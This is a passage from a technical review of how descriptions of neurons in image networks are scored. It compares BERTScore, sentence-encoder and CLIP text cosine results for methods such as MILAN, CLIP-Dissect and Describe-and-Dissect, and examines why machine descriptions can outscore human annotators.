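| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN has the highest score on every network. The fairest comparison is with captioning alone, because both versions learned from the same captions. The penalty raises the score by 0.01 to 0.08, so it helps by this measure, though hardly at all on the Places365 ResNet152.

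MILAN's lead of 0.09 to 0.16 over Network Dissection is harder to interpret. Some of the lead comes from style and length, because MILAN has learned the annotators' phrasing and Network Dissection's single label can't match every word of a longer caption well. MILAN even scores higher against the annotators than they score against each other (0.17 to 0.27 on these networks). Hernandez and colleagues present the experiment mainly as a sanity check on MILAN's models, not as direct evidence that the descriptions are useful.

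### Why logical formulas score near zero

A score of 0.01 means the formulas from Compositional Explanations are about as close to the human captions as random sentences are to each other. This is surprising, because the method starts from the same kind of concept labels as Network Dissection, which scores above 0.2 on every network.

Hernandez and colleagues give two reasons. The version of Network Dissection they ran uses several segmentation models that together recognize many concepts, while Compositional Explanations uses a fixed set of labeled images with fewer concepts. Compositional Explanations also produces complex formulas, with up to two logical connectives, which lowers precision. Its search did not penalize length, so little kept the formulas short.

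A description's unnatural form affects its BERTScore. In "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the connectives and parentheses are also tokens, and a human caption has few good matches for them. They also change the context of "water", so its vector may be further from the vector for "water" in a caption.

The formulas probably have low recall as well as low precision, either because they lack the words people used or because the connectives distort the vectors of the words they do contain. Raw RoBERTa scores are so close together that F1 is almost the simple average of precision and recall, and this remains true after rescaling. If the formulas had a recall of 0.24, equal to Network Dissection's overall score on the ImageNet AlexNet, an F1 of 0.01 would require a precision of about −0.22, which is much worse than random sentences would score.

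The content may also differ because the formulas and captions are based on different images. Hernandez and colleagues computed the formulas on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes, so a formula can be accurate for those images and still not fit the ones the annotators saw. If this were the main problem, the formulas should score clearly higher on the Places365 networks, which also work with scenes. They score 0.02 and 0.03 there, compared with 0.01 on the ImageNet networks.

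The near-zero scores therefore probably reflect both the form and the content of the formulas, and the experiment can't separate the two. Rewriting each formula as an ordinary phrase, such as "water or rivers that aren't blue", and scoring it again would show how much of the low score is due to form. Without such a test, the scores show that the formulas don't read like human captions, but not that they describe the neurons badly.

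### How well MILAN generalizes

Hernandez and colleagues also varied how much the test neurons differed from the training neurons. In the easiest tests, they trained MILAN on 90% of one network's neurons and tested it on the rest. In the others, they changed the architecture, the image dataset or the task.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | same network | 0.39 |
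| AlexNet, Places365 | same network | 0.47 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | same network | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | same network | 0.28 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | same network | 0.49 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | same network | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
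| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

MILAN's scores range from 0.27 to 0.52 across these changes. The transformer result is perhaps the most encouraging, because MILAN was trained only on convolutional networks and still scored about as well as it did on AlexNet after training on ResNet152.

Training MILAN on the same network it is tested on helps less than one might expect. On the Places365 ResNet152, it scores 0.28 after training on that network and 0.31 after training on all the others. The larger number of captions apparently made up for the unfamiliar network. The main exception is the Places365 AlexNet, where MILAN scores 0.47 after training on the same network and 0.37 after training on the others. But that test has only 137 neurons, and MILAN used just 46 different words to describe them, so a few stock phrases may account for much of the score.

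The scores also reflect both how well MILAN transfers and how easy the test captions are to match. Classifier neurons score lower than BigGAN neurons even when MILAN trains on the same network, with an average of 0.34 (weighted toward larger networks) compared with 0.51. Training on the other task lowers the classifier score by about 0.07 and the BigGAN score by 0.17, to 0.34. By this measure, BigGAN is the harder target, although Hernandez and colleagues conclude that going from BigGAN to classifiers is the hardest kind of generalization because it has the lowest score. BigGAN's high scores within a network come partly from its repetitive captions.

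The thirteen scores average 0.362, the same BERTScore that Dani and colleagues list for MILAN in their comparison with DeViL, so they probably took it from these results. In that case, DeViL's lead of 0.02 over MILAN is meaningful only if they computed DeViL's score with the same encoder, rescaling and method of combining the three captions.

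## Cosine similarity with sentence encoders and CLIP's text encoder

BERTScore matches texts token by token, using a vector for each token. A simpler metric encodes each text as a single vector and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Comparing "animal legs" with "the legs of animals" this way leaves no unmatched "the" or "of" to lower recall. The score depends on what the encoder learned to treat as similar. Researchers have scored neuron descriptions with all-mpnet-base-v2, which was trained on pairs of texts, and with CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on images paired with texts. The two encoders' scores for the same descriptions often differ by 0.3 or more, and sometimes give a different ranking of methods.

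### all-mpnet-base-v2: texts that belong together

This encoder comes from Sentence Transformers, an open-source library for turning texts into vectors. According to Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, a language model computes a contextual vector for each token, much as in BERTScore. The encoder then averages these vectors and scales the average to length one. The resulting vector has 768 numbers, whether the text is one word or a paragraph.

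The developers trained the encoder on batches of 1,024 pairs of texts. The task was to match each text with its partner in the batch. Training raised the cosine similarity of true pairs relative to all other combinations, which pushes unrelated texts apart.

The similarity score therefore depends on the pairs used in training. The developers collected 1.17 billion pairs, though 100,000 training steps use only about 102 million. Reddit comments supply 62% of the collection. Other pairs link questions to answers, titles to abstracts, or scientific papers to papers they cite. Few of the pairs are paraphrases. Training teaches the encoder to match texts that belong together even when their meanings differ, so it may give "sea lion" and "aquarium" a fairly high score.

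The training pairs closest to neuron captions are image captions from COCO and Flickr30k, two datasets of everyday photographs. These captions make up about 0.1% of the pairs, but their share of the actual training may be different because the developers sampled some datasets more heavily than others. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* rates all-mpnet-base-v2 highest in quality among the library's original general-purpose models, but warns that a good leaderboard result doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular task.

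### CLIP: texts that fit the same images

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both from scratch on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. The text encoder adds a marker to the end of the text and uses the marker's last-layer vector to represent the whole text. A final linear projection maps this vector into the space shared with images.

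The training task resembles the one for all-mpnet-base-v2, but each pair consists of an image and a text. If xᵢ is the vector for image i and yⱼ the vector for text j, both scaled to length one, CLIP computes the probability that text j belongs to image i as

exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ · yₖ / τ).

Training raises this probability for the true text, and also raises the probability of the true image given each text. The constant τ is also learned, and it ends at 1/100. A text whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's is then about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose cosine is 0.1 higher is about 22,000 times as probable. CLIP can therefore distinguish texts by very small differences in cosine.

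The cosine similarity between two CLIP text vectors is a by-product of training, which compares images with texts but never compares two texts. Each training batch contains 32,768 image-text pairs, which gives over a billion combinations of an image and a text. "Sea lion" and "seal" get similar vectors only because both have to match images that look alike.

### CLIP text cosine and CLIPScore

The best-known metric based on CLIP compares a text with an image. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined it as

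CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(text, image), 0).

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine between an image and a caption by 2.5 because the observed cosines ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. An image and a caption with a cosine of 0.35 therefore match extremely well, but two texts with a CLIP cosine of 0.35 would be very dissimilar compared with those in the neuron results below.

CLIPScore needs no human caption. Applied to a neuron's exemplar images, it would measure whether a description fits the images, while CLIP text cosine measures whether the description resembles a reference caption. Hessel and colleagues also define RefCLIPScore, the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the highest cosine between the candidate and any reference caption. *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) reports the text-only part separately as RefOnlyCLIP-S.

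Much of the evidence that CLIP can judge captions comes from versions that use the image, so it can't support a score that compares only text. On one set of expert ratings of photo captions, the image-based CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore had rank correlations of 0.512 and 0.530 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.392 for BERTScore.

### Why unrelated texts score high under CLIP

CLIP's text vectors all point partly in the same direction, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine similarity. Suppose a three-dimensional encoder gives every text a first coordinate of 0.8, placing "sea lion" at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "teapot" at (0.8, 0, 0.6). Both vectors have length one, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Without the shared first coordinate, it would be 0.

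More generally, let every text vector be c + r, where c is the same for all texts and r is perpendicular to it. If m is the squared length of c, then

cos(text 1, text 2) = m + (1 − m) × cos(r₁, r₂).

Two texts with nothing else in common have a cosine similarity of m. Solving for the similarity of the parts that differ gives (cos − m)/(1 − m), the same form as rescaled BERTScore with m as the baseline.

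CLIP's training does little to remove the component that all text embeddings share. If c is that component and r is the rest of a text's embedding, the text's score with image x is x·c + x·r. The x·c term is the same for every text, so it cancels when the loss compares texts for a given image. It also cancels when the loss compares images, as long as c makes about the same angle with all of them. The loss for all-mpnet-base-v2 compares texts with texts. A true pair can't score above 1, so the model has to lower the cosine of unrelated texts to create a wide gap. CLIP's loss pushes down the cosine between unmatched images and texts in the same way, but it never does this for two texts.

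Researchers disagree about where the shared direction comes from. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, trace it to the network's architecture. They show mathematically that a layer with random weights and a ReLU nonlinearity usually brings two vectors closer in direction, so many layers squeeze all outputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, the average cosine was 0.99. Images and texts start in separate cones, and the contrastive loss keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) argues that contrastive training alone can produce the separation, which still appeared in a simulation without the initial cones. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) reports that the text embeddings, before being scaled to length one, form an ellipsoid centered away from the origin.

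### How high is the floor?

Two random directions in 512 dimensions, the size of the vectors in one common CLIP model, usually have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. The published averages for CLIP's texts are much higher, but they differ widely:

- Liang and colleagues compared all pairs among 5,000 COCO captions. The average cosine was 0.51 and the lowest was 0.01. They apparently took the vectors from before the final projection, which CLIP text cosine includes.
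- *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) also used COCO and found an average of around 0.3 within each type of input. Subtracting the average vector and rescaling to length one brought this to zero.
- *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) reports 0.70 to 0.90 between prompts for an image generator. These scores come from a test that assigns prompts to classes by their closeness to class averages, so many of the texts were probably related.

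None of these figures is a floor for short neuron descriptions. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) has a more suitable design, comparing the ten class labels of CIFAR-10, a small image dataset, with all the ImageNet labels, most of which are unrelated to them. The labels cluster together, far from the images, as they also do in BLIP, another vision-language model. But the paper puts each label in the template "This is a photo of a …", and the repeated words probably raise the cosine further.

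The floor may also depend on model size. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) finds that the distance between the average image and the average text mostly shrinks as either encoder grows. This distance is a different quantity from the cosine between unrelated texts, but the finding is a reason not to assume that two CLIP models have the same floor.

The lowest average CLIP text cosine discussed in this section is 0.64, for descriptions of 26 output neurons. Unless those descriptions were worse than random, unrelated texts of this kind probably average no higher than about 0.64.

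CLIP and mpnet score on different scales, so a 0.70 from one doesn't indicate the same quality of description as a 0.70 from the other. MILAN's descriptions of ImageNet output neurons average 0.708 under CLIP, although they match the class names poorly and score only 0.279 under mpnet. CLIP-Dissect scores 0.702 under mpnet on a scene-recognition network, where 58% of its labels are exactly right.

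Researchers therefore set a high cutoff for near-duplicates. Bai and colleagues drop an extra label for a neuron if its CLIP text cosine with the best label exceeds 0.81. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) builds classifiers that make decisions from named concepts, and removes concepts that nearly repeat a class name or each other. It combines the CLIP and mpnet cosines, with cutoffs of 0.85 for class names and 0.9 for other concepts. The 0.9 cutoff treats "the ocean" and "the sea" as duplicates. The 0.85 cutoff removes "a car" for the class "automobile", but also "truck driver" for "truck", so a high score doesn't guarantee that two texts name the same thing.

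### Scoring output neurons by their class names

Oikarinen and Weng introduced both cosine similarities as scores for neuron descriptions. In their main class-name test, they average the scores over all 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compute the CLIP score with the text encoder of the ViT-B/16 model.

The methods also need images on which to record the neurons' activations. In the table, "ImageNet" under images means ImageNet's validation set.

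| Method | Images | Available words | CLIP text cosine | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden labels | 0.6929 | 0.2952 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | Free text | 0.7080 | 0.2788 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden labels | 0.7393 | 0.4201 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.7456 | 0.4161 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.7661 | 0.4696 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 |
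| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.9902 | 0.9746 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 | 20,000 words | 0.7300 | 0.3664 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 words | 0.7407 | 0.3945 |

The two encoders rank the older methods in opposite orders, with MILAN scoring 0.015 higher than Network Dissection under CLIP and 0.016 lower under mpnet. Both gaps are small, and without error estimates the safest reading is that the test can't separate the two methods. Switching CLIP-Dissect from Broden's labels to 3,000 common words also has opposite effects, slightly raising its CLIP score and slightly lowering its mpnet score.

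A high floor can't explain these reversals by itself, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change their order. But some texts may lie closer to the shared direction than others, and these texts would get a higher cosine with every reference. MILAN's descriptions are often generic, which could give them this advantage under CLIP. Subtracting the average text vector before scoring would test this. The published CLIP scores are so high that the researchers almost certainly didn't subtract it.

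CLIP-Dissect scores clearly higher than the other two methods with both encoders. A CLIP-based score might favor CLIP-Dissect because it chooses its labels with CLIP, but its lead is even larger with mpnet, which has no such connection.

### The word list can matter more than the method

CLIP-Dissect's scores vary more with its word list than scores vary between methods. With the same network, images and matching procedure, replacing 20,000 common words with the ImageNet class names raises the CLIP score by 0.20 and the mpnet score by 0.45. The scores rise because the method now chooses from 1,000 names that include the correct answers, not because it finds out more about the neurons.

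The 20,000 words are a harder test because most of the labels are single words and many class names have more than one word. A method that can only output "shark" can't get a perfect score for "great white shark". As the list grows from 3,000 to 20,000 words, more class names, or at least closer words, become available, and mpnet cosine rises from 0.42 to 0.53.

Oikarinen and Weng also report that CLIP-Dissect picks exactly the right class name for 95% of the neurons when all the names are available. These labels have a cosine of 1, so the overall average implies an average of (0.9902 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.80 for the other 5% with CLIP, and 0.49 with mpnet. The wrong class names therefore score about as well as the average label from the 20,000-word list, and slightly better with CLIP. Many of the mistakes are probably near misses, such as one dog breed for another, but they show that a wrong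 label can have a CLIP text cosine of 0.80.

The images also affect the scores. With the 20,000-word list, switching from ImageNet images to Broden's lowers CLIP-Dissect's scores by 0.05 and 0.13. These drops are about as large as CLIP-Dissect's lead over Network Dissection when both use Broden's labels. In that comparison, CLIP-Dissect used ImageNet images and Network Dissection used Broden's, so the lead may come more from the images than from the methods.

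A second test removes both differences by having both methods use Broden's images and labels. It uses a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes from Places365 and measures accuracy on the 267 neurons whose class names appear among Broden's labels.

| Method | Exactly right | CLIP text cosine | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 43.8% | 0.8887 | 0.6697 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58.1% | 0.9106 | 0.7024 |

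The accuracy result is better evidence for CLIP-Dissect, especially since Network Dissection had Broden's human labels for the images and CLIP-Dissect didn't. The accuracies differ by 14 percentage points, but the cosines differ by only 0.02 and 0.03. If the cosines cover the same 267 neurons, Network Dissection's wrong labels average 0.41 under mpnet and CLIP-Dissect's average 0.29. Network Dissection would then be wrong more often, but its wrong labels would be closer to the correct names. An average cosine can't distinguish a few bad mistakes from many slight ones, so accuracy is worth reporting whenever the correct name is on the list.

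### Tuning a method by mpnet cosine

Researchers also use these scores to choose between versions of a method. Oikarinen and Weng tested four rules for matching words to activations in CLIP-Dissect, again on the ResNet-50 output neurons. The bottleneck paper by Oikarinen and colleagues added a fifth, cos cubed, which cubes the values before taking their cosine so that strong activations count most. The scores below are averages over four sets of images.

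| Matching rule | mpnet cosine, 20,000 words | Exactly right, ImageNet class names |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.258 | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 0.426 | 68.4% |
| WPMI | 0.448 | 61.2% |
| Cos cubed | 0.4523 | 63.3% |
| SoftWPMI (CLIP-Dissect's default) | 0.4525 | 76.8% |

Mpnet cosine correctly scores the plain cosine rule far below the others, but it is much less informative about how the others compare. Cos cubed and SoftWPMI have nearly the same mpnet score, but SoftWPMI's accuracy at naming neurons is 13 percentage points higher. Rank reorder has a lower mpnet score than WPMI but higher accuracy. Some of this disagreement may come from the two word lists, since a rule could be good at finding a roughly correct word but bad at choosing among similar class names.

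### Describe-and-Dissect against MILAN

Bai and colleagues use the same network, class names and encoders to compare their method with MILAN.

| Metric | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text cosine | 0.7080 | 0.7598 | 0.0518 |
| mpnet cosine | 0.2788 | 0.4588 | 0.1800 |

MILAN's two scores are identical to those in Oikarinen and Weng's table, so they probably come from the same run. Describe-and-Dissect leads by 7% under CLIP and by 65% under mpnet, but much of that difference comes from the encoders' different scales. If CLIP's lowest score were 0.60, for example, rescaling its range to 0–1 would turn the CLIP scores into 0.27 and 0.40, a lead of 48%. Both encoders favor Describe-and-Dissect, which is reasonably good evidence that it names these classes better, and stronger evidence than its BERTScore lead of 0.008.

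CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words, which Bai and colleagues left out because of its word list, scores higher than Describe-and-Dissect on both cosines. Their experiment suggests that the list doesn't fully explain the higher scores. When they replaced the image captioner in Describe-and-Dissect with CLIP, which chose a word for each image from the same 20,000, its scores fell slightly, to 0.7583 and 0.4465. This version still uses a language model to summarize the words into a phrase, and a single word from the list may be closer to a class name than such a phrase is.

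In the smaller test of language models on 26 output neurons, the two cosines disagree with each other and with BERTScore:

| Language model | CLIP text cosine | mpnet cosine | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (default) | 0.6377 | 0.1403 | 0.8172 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.7607 | 0.4506 | 0.8340 |
| LLaMA2 | 0.7407 | 0.4726 | 0.8105 |

LLaMA2 is best by mpnet, second by CLIP and worst by BERTScore. With only 26 neurons, the difference of 0.02 between LLaMA2 and GPT-4 Turbo could easily be chance. The default model's low scores are harder to explain. It averages 0.7598 and 0.4588 over all 1,000 neurons, and the other two models score close to those averages on the 26, so these neurons don't seem unusually difficult. Something else may have gone wrong in the default run, in which case the apparent gain from newer language models is mostly a return to the method's normal performance.

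### From class names to hidden neurons

A label that would be right for an output neuron can be wrong for a hidden one. Oikarinen and Weng show a first-layer neuron of ResNet-152 that CLIP-Dissect labels "zebra", although it probably detects stripes. "Zebra" is an ImageNet class, so the same label would get a perfect score on that class's output neuron. Another early neuron responds to white backgrounds, but its label doesn't mention the background. Testing on output neurons can't reveal such errors because none of them represents stripes or backgrounds. When the references are human captions of hidden neurons, cosine similarity with a sentence encoder and with CLIP's text encoder rank MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect in opposite orders.

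Oikarinen and Weng tried to use class names to test descriptions of neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. For each image, they found the hidden neuron that contributed most to the predicted class. They then guessed the class whose name was closest to that neuron's description, averaging the cosine similarities from the sentence encoder and CLIP's text encoder. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions led to the right class for 10.3% of images, Network Dissection's for 3.4% and MILAN's for 2.3%. Random guessing would get 0.1%, so all three methods capture something about the neurons. But the test favors descriptions that resemble class names. If the most important neuron for a zebra image detects stripes, the correct description, "stripes", may lead to the wrong guess.

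Bai and colleagues instead start with the name of a class that ResNet-50 was not trained to classify. They use text embeddings to find the hidden neuron whose description is closest to that name, then measure how well the neuron's activations separate images of the class from other images. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a random image of the class than to a random other image, so 0.5 is chance.

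| Source of the new classes | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Places365 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Here the text cosine only selects the neuron, and the neuron's activations determine the score. A description that resembles the class name but misrepresents the neuron would usually lead to a poor classifier. The test covers only hidden neurons whose descriptions resemble a class name, so a correct description of a neuron that detects stripes or edges may never affect the result.

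## Scoring against several captions that disagree

MILANNOTATIONS has three human captions for each hidden neuron, but most metrics compare a description with one text at a time, so researchers have to combine three scores into one. How they combine them hardly matters when the captions nearly match, but many don't. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the example of a ResNet152 neuron that three people described as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These captions share no words, although the second fits most of what the other two name.

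### Mean, maximum and merged references

The mean gives every caption equal weight. The maximum uses only the closest caption, so a description scores well if it resembles what any one person wrote. The two can favor different descriptions when a neuron responds to two distinct things. Hernandez and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Suppose three people captioned it "dog faces", "cupcakes" and "dogs and cupcakes", and a sentence encoder gave these invented cosines:

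| Description | "dog faces" | "cupcakes" | "dogs and cupcakes" | Mean | Maximum | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog faces | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| dog faces and cupcakes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| various objects | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The maximum ranks "dog faces" highest, although it leaves out half of what the neuron responds to. The mean ranks the complete description highest, but it also ranks "various objects" above "dog faces", because a vague text can be moderately similar to every caption. The better choice depends on why the captions differ. If the person who wrote "cupcakes" had misread the images, the maximum would be better, because a description can score well without matching that caption.

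Adding a caption can lower the mean even if the description is good. "Dog faces" scores 1.00 against the first caption alone but averages 0.60 across all three. *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) warns that averaging can penalize diversity in this way. It also describes a weighted average that gives closer references more weight. A single setting controls how much more, so the result can fall anywhere between the mean and the maximum.

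Adding captions can only raise the maximum score, even if the captions are careless. *CIDEr* makes this objection to BLEU, which becomes more likely to match a poor reference as the number of references grows. But *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) notes a practical advantage of the maximum, which is that it comes from one specific reference, so anyone can look up the text that produced the score. In that paper's tests, averaging over at least three references improved translation metrics the most. More than three may help further. In the image-caption tests in *CIDEr*, the agreement of single-word ROUGE with human judgments rose from 0.63 with one reference to 0.77 with five.

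Another option is to merge the captions before comparing a description with them. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of image captioning, describes a variant of BERTScore that combines all the concepts in an image's captions into one embedding. A second metric in the survey merges the captions and the image into a single graph and gives more weight to concepts that several people mention.

With a sentence encoder, the simplest way to merge the three captions is to average their vectors. The last column of the table shows the cosine between each description and this average. This cosine equals the mean score divided by the length of the average vector, which is 0.80 here. The length is the same for every description of the neuron, so merging ranks them in the same order as the mean score does. But merging changes how much each neuron contributes to a method's overall score. The average vector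 is shorter when captions disagree, so merging raises the scores of those neurons most.

Joining the three captions into one long text works less well for BLEU and BERTScore. BLEU's brevity penalty would lower the score of a short description, and BERTScore's recall would fall because more caption words would lack a good match.

### MILAN scores higher than the annotators

Inter-annotator agreement measures how similar different people's captions for the same neuron are. Hernandez and colleagues measured it with BERTScore. The table shows their results beside the scores of MILAN and Network Dissection on the same networks.

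| Network | People against each other | Network Dissection | MILAN | MILAN's lead over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The remaining networks have similar agreement, with 0.26 and 0.24 for the two versions of BigGAN and 0.23 for DINO.

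MILAN's higher score than people doesn't show that it describes neurons better than they do. Network Dissection also scores higher than people on both versions of ResNet152, even though it gives each neuron only a single label from a fixed list. It's hard to believe that these labels are better than captions from people who looked at the images, so a method doesn't have to be excellent to pass the human score.

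The two figures may not be comparable, because a person's caption has only two other captions to match, while MILAN's description has three. Hernandez and colleagues don't say how they combined the captions for either figure. If they kept the highest score, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for BERTScore, MILAN had an extra chance at a good match. If they did this only for MILAN and averaged the scores between people, the effect could be about as large as MILAN's lead. For example, if a text's scores against different captions are independent and normally distributed around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.15, keeping the highest of three would add about 0.13 to the average.

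Bai and colleagues provide a partial check, because they computed both figures for the same 103 neurons of the ImageNet ResNet152. MILAN had a raw BERTScore of 0.8472 and the human captions had 0.8482 against each other, so MILAN's lead disappeared. Their version of MILAN had trained only on Places365 networks, but that alone doesn't explain the result. When Hernandez and colleagues tested the same transfer, MILAN scored 0.33, which is still well above the human agreement on any ImageNet network. Bai and colleagues' comparison favors the human figure, however, because they chose neurons on which at least two people seemed to agree.

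A machine can score higher than people and still write worse captions, even if the metric treats both in the same way. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues tested this on 500 everyday photographs in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021). For each photograph, they rated a human caption and captions from four models without knowing which was which. The ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, averaged accuracy and coverage of the important content, with small deductions for problems such as bad grammar. The automatic metrics compared every caption of a photograph with the same four captions by other people.

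| Caption writer | Rating | BLEU | BERTScore | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.56 | 26.2 | 0.938 | 111.5 |
| Best model | 4.25 | 33.3 | 0.946 | 141.8 |
| Worst model | 3.88 | 28.4 | 0.939 | 110.7 |

The best model scored higher than people on all three metrics, and even the worst scored higher on BLEU and, barely, on BERTScore. The largest gap in the ratings was in coverage, because people included details that the models left out. For a photograph of a broken fire hydrant, the human caption mentioned the rainbow in the spray and got a CIDEr score of 120.5, while a model's caption, "A red fire hydrant spraying water on a street", got 205.2. A correct detail can lower a caption's score if the reference captions leave it out.

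These captions are full sentences about single photographs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to neurons. But neuron captions are shorter and vary widely, so a typical phrase has at least as large an advantage over an individual one. Scoring people and machines against exactly the same captions, as in leave-one-out scoring, would also make the human figure fairer.

### Why a central text scores higher than a person's caption

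A calculation shows how large this advantage can be for cosine similarity. Suppose an encoder maps a neuron's three captions to unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, and every pair has a cosine of c. Each caption then has an average score of c against the other two.

Now consider a text whose vector points in the same direction as the sum v₁ + v₂ + v₃. The squared length of the sum is 3 + 6c: each vector contributes 1, and each of the three pairs contributes 2c. The dot product of v₁ with the sum is 1 + 2c. The cosine between the central text and any one of the captions is therefore

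(1 + 2c) / √(3 + 6c) = √((1 + 2c)/3).

This is higher than c unless the captions have identical vectors. No text can have a higher average score, because the average of its three dot products equals its dot product with the captions' average vector, which is largest when the text's vector points in the same direction as that average. If the pairs have different cosines, the same formula gives the highest possible average, with c as the average of their cosines.

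For n captions, the formula becomes √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n), which approaches √c as n grows. The three-caption figure is higher because a text can partly fit the particular wording of three people, but not of hundreds. The human scores below are the averages Bai and colleagues report for their 103 neurons.

| Encoder | People against each other | Upper bound, three captions | Upper bound, very many captions |
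|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Real descriptions may score far lower than these upper bounds, because an encoder may not place any readable text in exactly the central direction, and a method has no access to the three captions when it generates its description. But the bounds are so far above the human score, especially under mpnet, that a description could score twice as high as people do against each other and still be far below the bound.

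Each caption combines what the captions share with one person's choice of words and details. When we compare two people's captions, both sets of choices lower the cosine. A central text has no such choices, so only the other person's choices lower the cosine. It can therefore score higher without being more accurate. If all three people missed the same feature of the neuron, the central text would miss it too and still get the highest possible score.

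BERTScore matches individual tokens, so this formula doesn't apply to it exactly, but typical wording should help for much the same reason. MILAN uses a narrow vocabulary. Its 51,585 descriptions in Hernandez and colleagues' generalization tests contain 1,002 different words, compared with about 4,600 in the roughly 60,000 human captions. But typical wording probably doesn't fully explain why MILAN outscores people, because its penalty on generic phrases raised its BERTScore.

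### One description for every neuron

The same argument applies to a constant description, one fixed text given to every neuron. Its mean score over the dataset is the dot product of its vector with the average of all the reference vectors, so the highest possible mean score is the length of that average vector.

The length of the average caption vector depends on how similar the captions of different neurons are. If random pairs of captions have an average cosine of g, the squared length of the average vector is almost exactly g in a large dataset, so using the same description for every neuron could score at most about √g. This bound is 0.20 if g is 0.04, and 0.80 if g is 0.64. CLIP's text vectors share a common direction, so their g is high and a constant description could score well.

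A constant description could score higher than people do against each other whenever √g > c, or equivalently g > c². With the agreement that Bai and colleagues measured, g only has to exceed 0.62 under CLIP and 0.015 under mpnet. The mpnet threshold is so low because people's captions for the same neuron have little in common. Nearly all the captions are short phrases about things visible in pictures, so even an encoder that separates unrelated texts well could easily give random pairs an average cosine above 0.015. Bai and colleagues found that calling every neuron "depictions" gave a higher average score than any of the description methods they tested.

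*Cross-language Sentence Selection via Data Augmentation and Rationale Training* (2021) describes "hubs", vectors that are among the nearest neighbors of many others. Search systems often return the texts behind these vectors for unrelated queries. We could look for hubs among neuron descriptions by counting how many neurons have captions whose closest matches include a given description. A description that ranks near the top for hundreds of unrelated neurons is probably a hub.

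Using the maximum instead of the mean can reduce the advantage of a constant description. A central text scores about the same against all three captions, so it gains little from keeping only the best score. In the dog-and-cupcake example, "various objects" gains nothing, while "dog faces" rises from 0.60 to 1.00. The maximum is therefore worth reporting alongside the mean, even though a description can score well on it while omitting half of what a neuron responds to.

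### Keeping only neurons whose captions agree

Researchers can also leave out neurons whose captions disagree, as Bai and colleagues did for the hidden layers of the ImageNet ResNet152. They called a neuron "reliable" if two of its three captions had a CLIP cosine above 0.81, and randomly chose 103 such neurons. But the captions they kept still have an average CLIP cosine of only 0.7884, below the cutoff, and an average mpnet cosine of 0.1215.

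The average can be below the cutoff because only one of a neuron's three caption pairs has to pass. The third caption stays in the test, however different it is. A neuron with the captions "dog faces", "faces of dogs" and "cupcakes" would probably count as reliable. If the best pair for each neuron averaged 0.81, the other two pairs would have to average about 0.78 to give the reported figure. The best pairs must average more than 0.81, so the others average less than 0.78.

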